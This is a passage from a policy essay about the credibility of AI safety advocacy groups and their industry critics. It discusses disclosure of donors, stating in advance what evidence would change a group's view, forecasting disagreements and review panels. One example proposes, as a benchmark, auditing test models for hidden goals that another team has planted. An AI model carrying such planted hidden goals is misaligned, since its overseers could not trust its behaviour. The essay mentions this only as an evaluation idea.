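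Several groups say they want advanced AI once it is safe. MIRI presents its proposed ban as "breathing room" for research into the safe design of superhuman minds, and would let inspectors authorise some training runs for safety or medicine. People at MIRI have also written that never building superintelligence would be a great loss. But a group could want the technology in principle and still reject every real proposal to build it, so these statements would be more convincing if the groups described what evidence would satisfy them.

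The critics have interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and found that accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House had spread much of the criticism that followed Coxon's resignation. Johnston, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, agreed that well-funded safety groups also deserve scepticism. The study started from accounts already promoting the criticism, so it cannot show how much of the wider public's doubt came from industry. Some critics had no known industry ties. Money also cannot explain all the alarm, since Weiss-Blatt describes Stop AI, one of the most alarmed groups, as a poor organisation run by volunteers.

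### Ways to make advocates easier to trust

Disclosing funding is the simplest safeguard, and it already partly works. Weiss-Blatt could add up the grants because the main funders had published them. But American law does not require most advocacy nonprofits to name their donors publicly, as it does super PACs, the committees that can spend without limit on elections. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group backed by technology workers, has one of each, and together they have raised $11.7 million. Groups could voluntarily name their large donors and state whether those donors or their own senior staff own shares in AI companies. This would expose conflicts of interest, but it would do little about an organisation that had, in good faith, hired only people who agreed with its views.

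A group can deal with that problem more directly by stating in advance what would change its position. Andreessen complained that people who fear AI never say what would prove them wrong. In answer, a group could say, "We will support raising the training limit tenfold if auditors can find the hidden goals that another team has planted in at least 19 of 20 test models." It would have to publish the statement before anyone ran the test. Developers should likewise say in advance which result would make them support a halt.

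People do not always change their minds when they lose a bet, though. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected overpopulation to exhaust the world's resources, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive within ten years. Their prices fell, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576.07 but did not change his mind. This was partly excusable, because later researchers found that he would have won the same bet in most other ten-year periods since 1900. A good test should therefore depend less on luck, and several different tests would be better than one.

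It may also be hard to find tests that both sides accept as important. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute, itself funded by Open Philanthropy, had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics debate for eight weeks. At the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20% and the typical sceptic put it at about 0.1%, and neither figure had moved much. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030, but the answers to even the best of these would have closed only a small part of the gap.

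Donors could make it easier for a group to admit that its work is done. A foundation might promise two years of funding to any organisation that declares the danger over and then closes or finds a new purpose. The promise should cover only groups that had published their tests for whether the danger was over beforehand and seen those tests met. Otherwise it would pay people to give up while AI was still dangerous.

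A review panel could include people from both safety groups and AI companies. If they all agreed that a restriction could end, the finding would be unusually credible, because some of them had reasons to resist it. But they would often disagree, so the panel would also need enough members with no stake in either side to reach a decision, and it should publish dissenting members' objections.
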